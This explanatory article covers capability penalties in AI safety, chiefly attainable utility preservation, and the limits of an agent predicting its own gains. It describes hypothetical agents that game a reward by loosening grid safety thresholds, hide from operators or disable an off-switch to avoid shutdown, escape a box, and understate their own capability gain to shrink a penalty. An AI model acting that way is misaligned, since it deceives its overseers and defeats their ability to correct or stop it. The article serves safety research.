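# How Agents Estimate Their Own Gains in Capability: The Limits of Self-Prediction and the Incentive to Misjudge Oneself

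## Charging an agent for becoming more capable

A capability penalty is a term in an artificial agent's objective that lowers the agent's score when an action makes it more capable. AI safety researchers have proposed such penalties as a way to get useful work from a system whose designers may have stated its goal wrongly. The size of the penalty depends on the capability gain, which is how much an action changes the agent's ability compared with a stated alternative, usually doing nothing. In most versions of the idea, the agent itself must estimate this gain before it acts. To do so, it predicts how well a more capable version of itself would perform, and a higher prediction leads to a larger penalty.

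### Agents, rewards and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical feedback. At each step the agent is in some state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that the designers chose to mark what they want. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent's job is to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, usually with a discount factor, written γ and slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

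A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from a state onward. That total depends on how well the agent acts afterwards, and the standard theory assumes the best possible actions. Attainable value is the best expected score that ideal reasoning could reach from a situation, given what the agent has observed. The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the expected score if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. A cleaning robot at the top of a staircase has a low Q-value for rolling forward and a higher one for turning round. Some agents learn these values by trial and error. Others compute them with an internal predictive model of what will follow from their actions.

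### Why penalise ability at all

More ability helps an agent pursue almost any goal, including a wrong one. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved that in a range of environments most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent running and its options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that "most" here means most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, which leaves open which rewards real training produces. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a modest version of the same conclusion, that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not, but not certain, to pick the action that strictly enlarges what it can bring about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model an agent that maximises an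 approximation of its designer's preferences, which are too complex to write down. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. In one of their illustrations, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, which takes considerable competence.

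### The general form

In its simplest form the penalised objective is

score = task reward − λ × estimated gain

where λ (lambda) is a number the designers choose. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the penalty. As λ grows, the agent gives up more and more task reward to avoid becoming more capable, and at some point it may do nothing useful.

Suppose an agent has two days to sort parcels and earns one point per parcel. It can sort 10 a day by hand, or spend the first day getting control of the depot's conveyors and sort 40 on the second. The job then ends, so nothing it does on the second day affects its later prospects. Compared with idling or sorting by hand on the first day, getting control of the conveyors raises the most it can earn on the second by 30 points, from 10 to 40.

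| First day | Parcels, day one | Parcels, day two | Gain | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Sort by hand | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Take the conveyors | 0 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 10 |

The conveyor plan scores 40 − 30λ and manual work scores 20, so the agent switches to manual sorting once λ exceeds 2/3. It chooses the conveyors at λ = 0.5 and sorts by hand at λ = 1.

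### Attainable utility preservation

The best-known penalty of this kind is attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner proposed in 2018 and developed as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. The published version had a narrower purpose than limiting capability: it was meant to stop agents from doing collateral damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, have the designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside the task reward R. These can be random. The agent then pays for any change in how well it could pursue them:

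penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here ∅ is the action of doing nothing, Qᵢ is the Q-function for the i-th auxiliary reward, and the scale is typically the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. Turner and his co-authors loosely interpret λ as the designers' belief about how wrong R might be. They suggest lowering it gradually until the agent becomes effective, so that any error is towards too much caution.

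The bars in the formula make the penalty an absolute difference, so it applies to gains in ability as well as losses. A robot is penalized for breaking a vase, which makes it worse at every goal involving vases, and for acquiring resources, which makes it better at many goals at once. Gains were included because an agent that expects its operators to shut it down can raise its ability at nearly everything by hiding from them. If only losses were penalized, it could hide without penalty.

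The penalty depends on the baseline, the alternative against which the agent measures a gain. An agent that compares the present with the starting state is penalized even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. An agent that compares the present with a world in which it never acted has an incentive to undo its own work. After earning a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, it puts the vase back to break, because the vase broke in the comparison world. Turner and colleagues settled on stepwise inaction, where the agent compares acting now with doing nothing now, afresh at each step. Doing nothing then never incurs a penalty, and the agent is penalized only once for each effect.

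Stepwise inaction has its own problem with delayed effects. Suppose an agent will shut down in two steps unless it disables a switch, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch now hardly differs from idling now and disabling it a moment later, so the penalty is only 1. Comparing it with actual shutdown would make the penalty 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments. The remedy was to simulate several more steps of idling after each option before comparing them. A different flaw, for which Turner had no clean fix, came up in his 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. If an agent opens a door on its way out and the wind will now break a vase inside, closing the door would count as interfering with the new default, so the agent leaves it open.

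Auxiliary goals also leave a gap. An agent gains power chiefly to serve its own task, and a clever one might become far better at that task while its measured ability at the auxiliary goals stayed flat. In 2020 Turner reworked the penalty around the agent's own reward. The new version leaves out whatever an action earns on the spot, so that the agent can do its job, and charges only for increases in what it could attain later:

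penalty = λ × max(V after acting − V after doing nothing, 0) / (V now − Q of doing nothing)

V is the expected value the agent can attain for R. The denominator is what the agent would lose by idling for one step. Dividing by this keeps the charge from shrinking when the agent is already so capable that further gains are small in absolute terms. In the parcel case, the conveyors bring a gain of 30 and the denominator is 40 − 10 = 30, so the charge is exactly λ points, and the agent declines the conveyors only when λ exceeds 20. A λ tuned for one version can't be reused in another.

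Turner argued in 2018 that the penalty would also cover self-improvement. A known weakness of the 2020 version is that an agent can lower its measured ability by restricting its own later actions. By the time of the AXRP interview, he leaned towards thinking that utility maximisation offers no clean way to stop an agent from taking power, though he still thought some measure of ability at the main goal might work. He also expected competition to push λ down, as firms that wanted more from their systems each allowed a little more impact.

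### What the early tests showed

The 2019 experiments used five gridworlds, board-like environments with a few dozen states. In the first three, the agent had to reach a goal square without shoving a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing human or disabling its off-switch. In the fourth it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and in the fifth it had to leave alone a pallet on its way to a person. With 30 random auxiliary goals and simulated look-ahead, the penalised agent got the best outcome in all five. An ordinary reward-maximiser failed the first three. An agent penalised only for losses failed the off-switch test, and so did one without look-ahead. Above λ = 1 the agent would not finish a level, because ending the episode wiped out its ability at every auxiliary goal and left a net reward of 1 − λ for arriving.

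*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life that has billions of states, using a single auxiliary goal. On one task, the penalised agent earned 111% of the reward of an unpenalised agent with 39% of the side effects. On another, it caused only about a quarter fewer side effects. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight, λ, far enough, the agent stopped moving.

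These results are about collateral damage. No action in either test bed makes the agent a better reasoner, so its ability changes only when its surroundings do. The own-reward version has been tested even less. Turner checked it on the off-switch gridworld, where the agent resisted correction only when λ was 0.125 or lower. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one small grid.

### Work since then

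In his 2022 thesis, Turner presented the method as a way to reduce an agent's impact and said he had no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking. Later researchers have mostly kept the comparison with a cautious default but changed what goes into it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the penalty to agents that cannot see the full state of the world. The agent assigns probabilities to possible states and is penalized for the average change in the expected value of the auxiliary goals between its beliefs before and after acting. The penalty ranks fourth among five strictly ordered objectives, below deference to humans, access to the off-switch and truthfulness, and above the task. Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure has an upper bound proportional to the errors in the learned objectives and in the planning. The guarantee therefore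 assumes an accurate estimate without showing that the agent will produce one.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty of the same form to language-model agents. They use scores from outside evaluators instead of the agent's own Q-values, and a λ that adjusts to observed failures. Other approaches avoid estimating the agent's gain. Marklund and colleagues analyse a limit that keeps the agent's policy close to an uninformed one, and prove that for some flawed objectives the right limit gives better results than the uninformed policy alone. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead bases the agent's objective on managing the power of humans, and supports this with a gridworld experiment.

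### Where the agent's own estimate enters

The formulas of attainable utility preservation use values that assume perfect play from some point on. A working agent has to rely on an estimator, either part of the agent or a separate system, to produce the figure used in the penalty. Turner and colleagues proved that in a finite world, with endless exploration, the learned Q-values and the penalty computed from them converge to the correct ones, so the difference can vanish in a small gridworld. In SafeLife, the researchers trained a neural network on the auxiliary Q-function for a million steps and then froze it. Turner and colleagues call the learned function a "stand-in" for the optimal one. The own-reward version needs little more than a prediction of attainable value for the main task, which Turner counted as a practical advantage. But when an action would improve the agent's own reasoning,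 the estimator must predict what a better reasoner than itself could achieve.

An agent may also use its predictions twice, once to choose a plan and once to compute the charge. Suppose the parcel-sorting agent believes that the conveyors would let it sort 25 parcels, when the true figure is 40. If it uses 25 for both purposes, then at λ = 1 the plan scores 25 − 15 = 10, and the agent still sorts by hand. If it plans with 40 but computes the charge with 25, the plan scores 40 − 15 = 25, and the agent uses the conveyors, which its designers meant to prevent. The error does no harm here when it affects both figures, but it adds 15 points to the plan's score when it affects only the charge.

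Can an agent estimate how much more capable an action would make it? Will it estimate honestly if a low estimate earns it a higher score?

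## Attainable, actual and believed ability

An agent's ability can mean what the best possible reasoning could achieve from its position, what the agent would actually achieve, or what the agent thinks it would achieve. All three tend to rise when the agent gains money or tools. When it becomes a better reasoner, they can change by different amounts, so the size of a capability penalty depends on which one the designers measure.

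### The three quantities

Write h for the agent's situation, including everything it has observed so far, and E for an average over the outcomes that those observations leave open. Then:

attainable value: V*(h) = the largest E[score | h, π] that any policy π achieves

actual ability: A(h) = E[score | h, πₐ], where πₐ is the policy that the agent's real reasoning produces

believed ability: B(h) = the estimator's figure for A(h)

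V* is a maximum over policies that can use only what the agent has observed, so attainable value does not assume knowledge of hidden facts. It does assume an ideal reasoner that draws every conclusion its observations support, instantly and without using any resources. Actual ability keeps the same probabilities but replaces the ideal reasoner with the real agent, including its time limits, habits and mistakes. Believed ability is a number the estimator produces, and it may be wrong.

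Each quantity has its own gain, which compares an action a with doing nothing (∅) for one step:

ΔV* = V*(after a) − V*(after ∅)

ΔA = A(after a) − A(after ∅)

ΔB = B(after a) − B(after ∅)

Each "after" value is an average over what the agent might observe next. If the action changes the estimator, ΔB also depends on whether the old or the new estimator is used for scoring, a problem discussed in a later section.

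Actual ability can never exceed attainable value, because the agent's own policy is one of those that the maximum covers. Call the difference between them the shortfall, D = V* − A. It follows that

ΔA = ΔV* − ΔD

An agent can do better in practice because its position has improved or because it makes better use of the position it has. A penalty on ΔV* applies only to the improvement in position.

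### A safe with 1,000 codes

A safe has a three-digit code, so there are 1,000 possibilities. The agent has one free step and must then dial a single code. It scores 1 if the safe opens and 0 if not. If it has no information about the code, it dials at random.

Suppose first that a slip of paper with the code lies on a desk, and that a guard will take it away at the end of the step. Someone who hasn't read the slip can't work out the code by thinking. Reading the slip raises all three quantities from 0.001 to 1.

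Now suppose there is no slip, but the agent already knows that the code is the last three digits of 7 to the power of 4,323. An ideal reasoner knows at once that the code is 343, so attainable value is 1 whether or not the agent spends its free step on arithmetic. The agent's actual chance on the first try is 1 in 1,000 until it does the calculation.

Finally, suppose there is neither a slip nor a formula, but a memory fault convinces the agent that it has read the code 417. That code is as likely as any other, so attainable value and actual ability stay at 0.001 while believed ability rises to 1.

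| During the free step | Attainable gain | Actual gain | Believed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the slip | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The agent works out the code | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| A fault plants a false memory | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |

The believed gains from reading and from arithmetic are calculated assuming the agent estimates its ability accurately. With λ = 2, a penalty on attainable gain leaves the agent 1 − 2 × 0.999 = −0.998 for reading the slip, so it prefers to idle. The same penalty is zero for the arithmetic, although the arithmetic opens the safe just as surely. Penalties on actual gain and on believed gain each deter both reading and arithmetic, but the penalty on believed gain also applies to the memory fault, which did the agent no good.

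These figures depend on the deadline. If the slip stayed on the desk for another step, the agent could idle now and read it later, so reading it now would bring no attainable gain. The figures also depend on how the agent is scored. If it could try as many codes as it liked and was scored only on whether it eventually opened the safe, it would succeed without knowing the code, so learning the code would not change its actual ability. If each try took a step, knowing the code would save about 500 steps on average.

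### Harder cases

Money is the simplest of these. Suppose someone offers money to the parcel-sorting agent from the previous section. The best use of the money is to rent a machine that sorts 30 more parcels, but the agent would think only of hiring a helper, who sorts 8 more. The attainable gain is 30 parcels and the actual gain is 8.

A faster algorithm has the opposite effect. If an agent can now plan in a minute what used to take a day, its actual ability may rise a great deal, provided that time was what limited it. Its attainable value does not change, because that is the value it could achieve if reasoning took no time.

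An agent may discover an ability it already had. For example, a robot that assumed its arm could lift 10 kilograms may find that it can lift 20. If it had read the arm's specification earlier, ideal reasoning would already have counted the extra strength, so only its actual and believed ability rise. If nothing it had observed settled how much the arm could lift, its attainable ability rises too. If it had been lifting 20-kilogram crates all along without knowing their weight, it performs as before and only its believed ability changes.

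Some gains in ability are temporary, so their size depends on when one measures them. An agent that rents a machine for a day, for example, loses the added ability when the rental ends. Turner's 2018 version of attainable utility preservation included one comparison of attainable utility immediately after the action and another at the end of the plan. He suggested penalizing the larger difference, partly to catch temporary self-improvements.

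An agent's gain in ability is harder to measure when it picks up a tool with unknown uses. Suppose the agent picks up an unlabelled machine that has a 10% chance of sorting 50 extra parcels, and trying it carries no risk or penalty. An ideal reasoner would try it, so the attainable gain is an expected 5 parcels. An agent that never experiments has an actual gain of zero. If it later sees someone else use the machine, its ability may jump by 50 parcels without it taking any action that the penalty could apply to.

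Plans cause a similar difficulty. At a talk Turner gave on power for the web forum LessWrong, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked whether an agent in a box that can think of a good escape plan already has the power it would have outside. Measured by attainable value, it largely does, because that value is a maximum over policies, including the escape plan. Turner called this the big issue with thinking about power in terms of optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs does not expect to gain power by carrying out a plan it already has. It gains power when something surprises it, for instance when it thought escape was too hard and someone lets it out. Comparing each action with doing nothing solves only part of the problem. Escaping now counts as a gain if the chance is about to pass, but if the door will stay open, each step towards it counts as a gain of at most the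 value lost in a short delay.

### Turner's argument about self-improvement

Turner's 2018 argument that his penalty would cover self-improvement concerns the generic kind, which helps with almost any goal. He conjectured that the charge for it would be steep, on four premises, the last of them partly implicit:

1. An agent sets out to improve itself only once it recognises that doing so would help with its task.
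2. To help, the improvement must make the agent more capable for at least one step of the current epoch, the long period over which it plans.
3. The penalty looks ahead at least as far as the epoch lasts and includes a comparison straight after the action, so it covers that step.
4. A generic improvement helps with nearly all the auxiliary goals at once, so the changes add up to a large charge.

The task score in this version ran from 0 to 1, so an agent would never choose an action with a scaled penalty above 1. Turner concluded that the agent would make only the small, task-specific improvements that its job required. The penalty would therefore seem to prevent an uncontrolled takeoff, in which an agent keeps making itself more capable. He drew the same contrast elsewhere in the proposal, where he said that tuning an algorithm for the job at hand changes how well an agent could achieve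 most goals far less than inventing a powerful, widely applicable optimisation method does.

The argument works well for improvements in equipment. A second arm or a faster motor raises the best achievable result for many goals, and the penalty applies to each of these increases.

The argument has a problem with improvements in reasoning, because "capable" means different things in its second and third premises. An improvement helps the agent with its task by raising its actual ability, but the penalty measures attainable value, which does not depend on the agent's skill at finding the best action. Suppose the agent rewrites its planning software and changes nothing else. The attainable gain is then zero for every auxiliary goal, and adding more goals does not change this. If the rewrite uses up time, the agent may incur a small penalty for the lost steps, but it incurs none for its better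 planning.

One possible defence is that an agent which always found the best action would have no use for better reasoning, so there would be nothing to deter. Turner said much the same in a later discussion: if an internal change makes no difference in the formal model, an agent following the optimal policy would expect no benefit from it and wouldn't make it. This is correct for an ideal agent, but a real one chooses imperfectly and can benefit from a better planner. The penalty would then guard only against an ideal agent, which nobody has built.

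A better defence starts from the fact that a working estimator has to treat a result as unknown until someone has calculated it. If the agent can ask an outside calculator for the safe's code, its predictive model may treat the display as having 1,000 equally likely readings. Any value computed from that model then rises from 0.001 to 1 when the agent reads the answer, just as with the slip of paper, and the penalty counts this increase. The penalty would apply to the agent's own thinking in the same way only if the predictive model also represented that thinking as a process with uncertain results. Turner's 2018 model has no way to represent this, because it includes the agent's actions and the observations that come back from the environment, but not the reasoning in between.

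Turner listed embedded agency, the problem of agents that are part of the world they reason about, among the flaws of his proposal. He wrote that his reasons for expecting a large penalty on self-improvement were informal and that his set-up did not allow a formal treatment. He also expected the penalty to be less robust for less intelligent agents, which might not model how closely their abilities at different goals are connected.

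### Why the best possible policy is a poor yardstick

Attainable value can also overstate the ability an agent already has. In the TurnTrout talk, Turner imagines a person whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. This person is still quite powerful when measured by optimal value. Human brains are not secure systems, and some bizarre sequence of twitches would probably incapacitate everyone watching, much as flashing lights can set off an epileptic seizure. An optimal policy would begin with those twitches, but no real person could find them.

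An inflated starting point makes later gains look small. Suppose a prisoner would survive the soldiers with probability 0.9 with ideal reasoning, but only 0.01 with the prisoner's real reasoning. A bribe makes the soldiers leave, so survival becomes certain in both cases. The attainable gain from the bribe is 0.1 and the actual gain is 0.99, so a penalty on attainable gain counts only about a tenth of the actual gain.

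Turner's preferred solution was to measure power relative to a particular algorithm. The algorithm receives a history of observations and a goal, then chooses what to do, and the measure is how well it does on average across many goals. Two audience members raised difficulties. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, had no good sense of how to define which solutions a human can find and which a given AI can find. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's data or stopping its search after a fixed time, but said he had no clean answers yet. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that a trained system, such as one that plays Atari games, has no obvious place to insert a different goal. Turner replied that separating the algorithm from the goal was a useful abstraction for now, and agreed that anyone implementing the measure would have to worry about this problem.

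A comment under the talk applies the idea by penalizing an action according to how well the agent expects that it would itself pursue a wide range of goals afterwards. An agent that steps towards a button granting omnipotence would expect to keep walking, so even the first step would receive a large penalty. But if the step also leads towards the agent's ordinary task, the agent may expect the penalty to keep it away from the button, and the step would then receive only a small one.

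Turner's later theory also moved away from assuming that agents choose optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli note that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and they analyse decision-makers that range from optimal to random.

### Building cognitive limits into the measure

The most developed measures of bounded ability concern people. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an AI system estimates how many goals a person could reach, given how that person really makes decisions. It models the person as sometimes following habit or social norms and otherwise choosing among actions with a precision β (beta). The choice is random at β = 0 and approaches perfection as β grows.

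The measure also separates the person's beliefs from their results. One value is the estimate that guides the person's choices. It is deliberately cautious and assumes that the AI system will do the worst thing it has not committed to avoid. A second value is the probability that the person reaches the goal under the AI system's real policy, and only this value counts towards their power. The two correspond roughly to believed and actual ability. They can differ in unwelcome ways. For example, the paper warns that the system might leave people with false beliefs about one another where correct beliefs would make them less successful.

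Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from a list of axioms:

power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of C^ζ

C is the probability, discounted for delay, that the person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours goals the person can reach reliably, and the paper calls 2 a natural choice. Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

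The effect of bounded reasoning is clearest in their example of a menu. An AI system offers a person k options, each of which fulfils a different goal. The person picks the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), which falls as the menu grows. Power is greatest at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which for β = 3 and ζ = 2 comes to 19 options. The formula gives these values in bits:

| Options | Perfect chooser | β = 5 | β = 3 |
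|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 |

Going from 19 options to 100 raises attainable ability, the power of a perfect chooser, by 2.4 bits. It lowers the actual ability of a person with β = 3 by almost a bit, because they now find the option they want only 17% of the time. Better reasoning raises actual ability, a gain that Turner's formula leaves out. If the menu stays at 100 options and the person's precision β rises from 3 to 5, their power goes from 1.5 bits to 5.2, while a perfect chooser's stays at 6.6.

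The gain appears only because *Model-Based Soft Maximization* lets precision, β, differ from state to state. This gives the AI system a reason to bring about states in which people think more clearly. If β were fixed in advance, the measure would respond to new options but not to better use of them. The paper's gridworld experiment did not test this feature. The robot learned to raise a simulated person's power by unlocking a door, which changed what the person could reach but not how they reasoned.

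Another approach infers ability from behaviour. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures how much information an agent's actual actions carry about the states that follow. It compares this figure with its theoretical maximum in two text-based games, a grid with boxes in the way and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. As boxes or disks were added, the figure fell further below the maximum, and the agents' rewards fell too. This is consistent with harder problems widening the gap between attainable and actual ability. The agents ran on language models from 2024, which are far weaker than current ones, but the method does not depend on the model.

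Influence is not the same as success at a goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One interface lets the person flip seven switches that have no bearing on any of the goals, and offers 9 bits of potential influence. Another lets the person reach every goal but offers only 3.7 bits, so a measure of potential influence ranks it lower. Measuring the influence a person actually exerts doesn't capture success either, because someone who pursues a known goal by a fixed plan acts predictably and scores zero, however well the plan works. The method used by Song and his co-authors depends on a varied record of behaviour, so they prompt their agents with different goals.

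A penalty on actual ability would therefore need a task or set of goals to score against, and a model of how the agent really searches for plans, including its time limits and error rate. That model would have to be accurate and would have to change whenever an action changed the agent's reasoning. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that results about a modelled person apply to the real one only as far as the model is right, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour. Under a capability penalty, the convenient error would be to model the agent as reasoning worse than it does.

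Researchers can estimate a person's precision by observing their choices. An agent can likewise check a model of its present reasoning against its own record, but it has no such record for a version of itself that has never run.

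## Why an agent cannot fully model a more capable self

An agent with no track record for its upgraded self might try to deduce from the design what that version will do. This is hard because memory, computing time, knowledge and what can be proved are all limited, and because a prediction can change what the agent does. Each of these obstacles rules out some predictions, but none rules out every useful estimate of a capability gain.

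### Storing a complete self-model

Theorists often start from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It acts on its environment from outside, like someone playing a video game, so it never has to model itself.

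Real agents are embedded in the world they reason about, so they are smaller than that world, and their own actions can change them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that to model its world in every detail, such an agent would also have to model itself in every detail. The self-model would then be as large as the whole agent.

A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. A model with fewer than n bits has fewer possible descriptions than there are states, so it must describe some different states in the same way. If the model uses all n bits, the agent has no memory left for parcels or conveyors. An upgraded agent with twice the memory has 2²ⁿ possible states, and the present agent cannot tell most of them apart.

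This excludes a complete record of the agent's state, but the agent can still store its own source code, which may be far shorter than the memory the program uses when it runs. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own full text and calculate with it. The agent can also store a summary of its state that leaves out most of the detail.

Even unlimited computing power may not let an agent predict itself. AIXI, a theoretical agent with infinite computing power, considers only environments that a program can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's own choices. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) examines a version of AIXI that tries to predict its own actions as well as its observations. Those actions are too complex for any of its hypotheses to represent, so it is not guaranteed to learn to predict correctly.

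### Working out what a program will do

An agent can have its successor's full source code and still not know what the program will do. The agent in front of the safe was in this position when it had a formula for the code but hadn't done the arithmetic. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty, in which the agent has all the facts it needs but hasn't worked out what follows from them.

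An agent could find out what its successor would decide by running the successor's program. But if the successor needs an hour to decide, a simulation on the same hardware also takes about an hour, and by then the agent has in effect already used the upgrade. A shortcut sometimes exists, but not always. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that, for any reasonable time limit, some problems can be solved within the limit but no program can solve them substantially faster.

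An agent that compares many hypotheses about the world finds it even harder to model itself, because each hypothesis gets only a fraction of the agent's computation. Suppose it runs every 20-bit program, about a million of them, for one second each, which takes 12 days. For one of those programs to model the agent exactly, it would have to reproduce 12 days of calculation in one second. Each extra bit of program length doubles the agent's running time, but each program still gets only one second.

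Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program, however long it runs, can correctly decide for every program whether that program will ever finish. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano give a related argument in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Suppose a procedure could predict the output of any program. Someone could then write a program that uses the procedure to predict its own output, and returns 0 if the prediction is 1 and 1 otherwise. The procedure's prediction for this program would always be wrong.

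The argument rules out a predictor that is right about every program, but not one that is right about many, and designers could favour upgrades that are easy to analyse. But an upgrade is usually worth having because it finds answers that the present agent cannot. A chess program can expect to lose to a stronger program, but it cannot predict all of that program's moves in the time available. If it could, it could play those moves itself and would be just as strong.

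An agent cannot predict the particular choices of a more capable later self, so researchers study how it can reason about that self without predicting them. They call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked on the difficulty of writing characters more intelligent than himself. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to planning a route through an unfamiliar city without planning each step, and relying on a later self to deal with the details.

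### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar limit from a different direction. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against theories that claim to foresee the course of history:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

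Popper supported the second step by arguing that people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full, with good grounds for believing it, would already have made it. He extended the point to machines, arguing that a calculating machine cannot finish predicting its own future results until after they occur.

The argument rules out predictions that require the agent to have its later knowledge already. In the safe example, before doing the arithmetic, the agent cannot predict that it will dial 343, because it would then already know the code. It can still predict that it will soon know the code and that the safe will open. The gain of 0.999 is the same whichever code is right, so the agent can estimate the gain without knowing the code.

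An agent's gain in capability is harder to estimate when it depends on something the agent has yet to discover. Suppose the parcel-sorting agent plans to spend a day studying the depot's machinery. It may find a way to double its speed, or it may find nothing. Popper's argument implies that the agent cannot predict what it will find, though it may still be able to forecast its average performance.

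Popper's second step is close to true by definition, so it is hard to dispute, but it applies only to what the predictor doesn't yet know. A teacher can predict what a pupil will learn next week, and a more knowledgeable outside estimator could do the same for an agent. Popper himself accepted that scientists can predict social developments that don't depend on new knowledge.

### Löb's theorem

An agent that can't follow its successor's reasoning could still rely on the successor's conclusions without checking each one if it could prove that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out such a proof.

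Let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". One might expect T to prove □P → P ("if T proves P, then P is true") for every statement P. Löb showed that it can do so only for statements it already proves:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". Logicians can construct such sentences using Kurt Gödel's methods.

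1. Assume that T proves □P → P.
2. If T proves S, then T also proves □S → P, because the two are equivalent.
3. If T proves S, then T also proves □S, because it can check its own proof.
4. So if T proves S, it proves P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □S → □P.
5. Together with step 1, this means that T proves □S → P.
6. That statement is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
7. T therefore proves □S, and by step 5 it proves P.

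Suppose an agent acts only when T proves the action safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule but searches for proofs much faster. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that any action the successor takes will be safe. It knows that the successor will have a proof in T, so it must show, for every action the successor might take, that if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe. The agent therefore cannot give general approval in advance and leave the successor to work out which actions are safe.

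A successor with a stronger system doesn't help. If that system proves everything T proves and more, vouching for it includes vouching for T. The agent can vouch for some weaker systems, but each generation must then reason with a weaker system than the last. This difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, is part of the study of *tiling agents*, which LessWrong describes as agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves in a repeating pattern.

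*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) attributes the problem to the agent having to affirm every judgement its successor might make, when it can't affirm even the soundness of its own reasoning. One way round this is to use the successor only as a theorem-proving assistant, which thinks but does not act. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

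The obstacle extends beyond arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own reasoning, as S does. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

This obstacle may matter less for a capability penalty, which needs a number rather than a proof that the successor is right about everything. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about an agent's environment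 depend on assumed prior probabilities, which makes them no more reliable than statistical calculations. The obstacle would matter more if designers required a proved upper limit on the gain and the proof relied on trusting the successor's own reasoning.

### The procrastination paradox

Agents that trust their successors too easily can fail in a different way. For example, an agent's only goal might be that someone eventually presses a button. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to the next day's version of itself. It leaves the job whenever it can prove that the button will still be pressed.

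Suppose the agent trusts its later self's proofs. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will press it. In both cases someone presses the button, so the agent doesn't need to act today. Every later version can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

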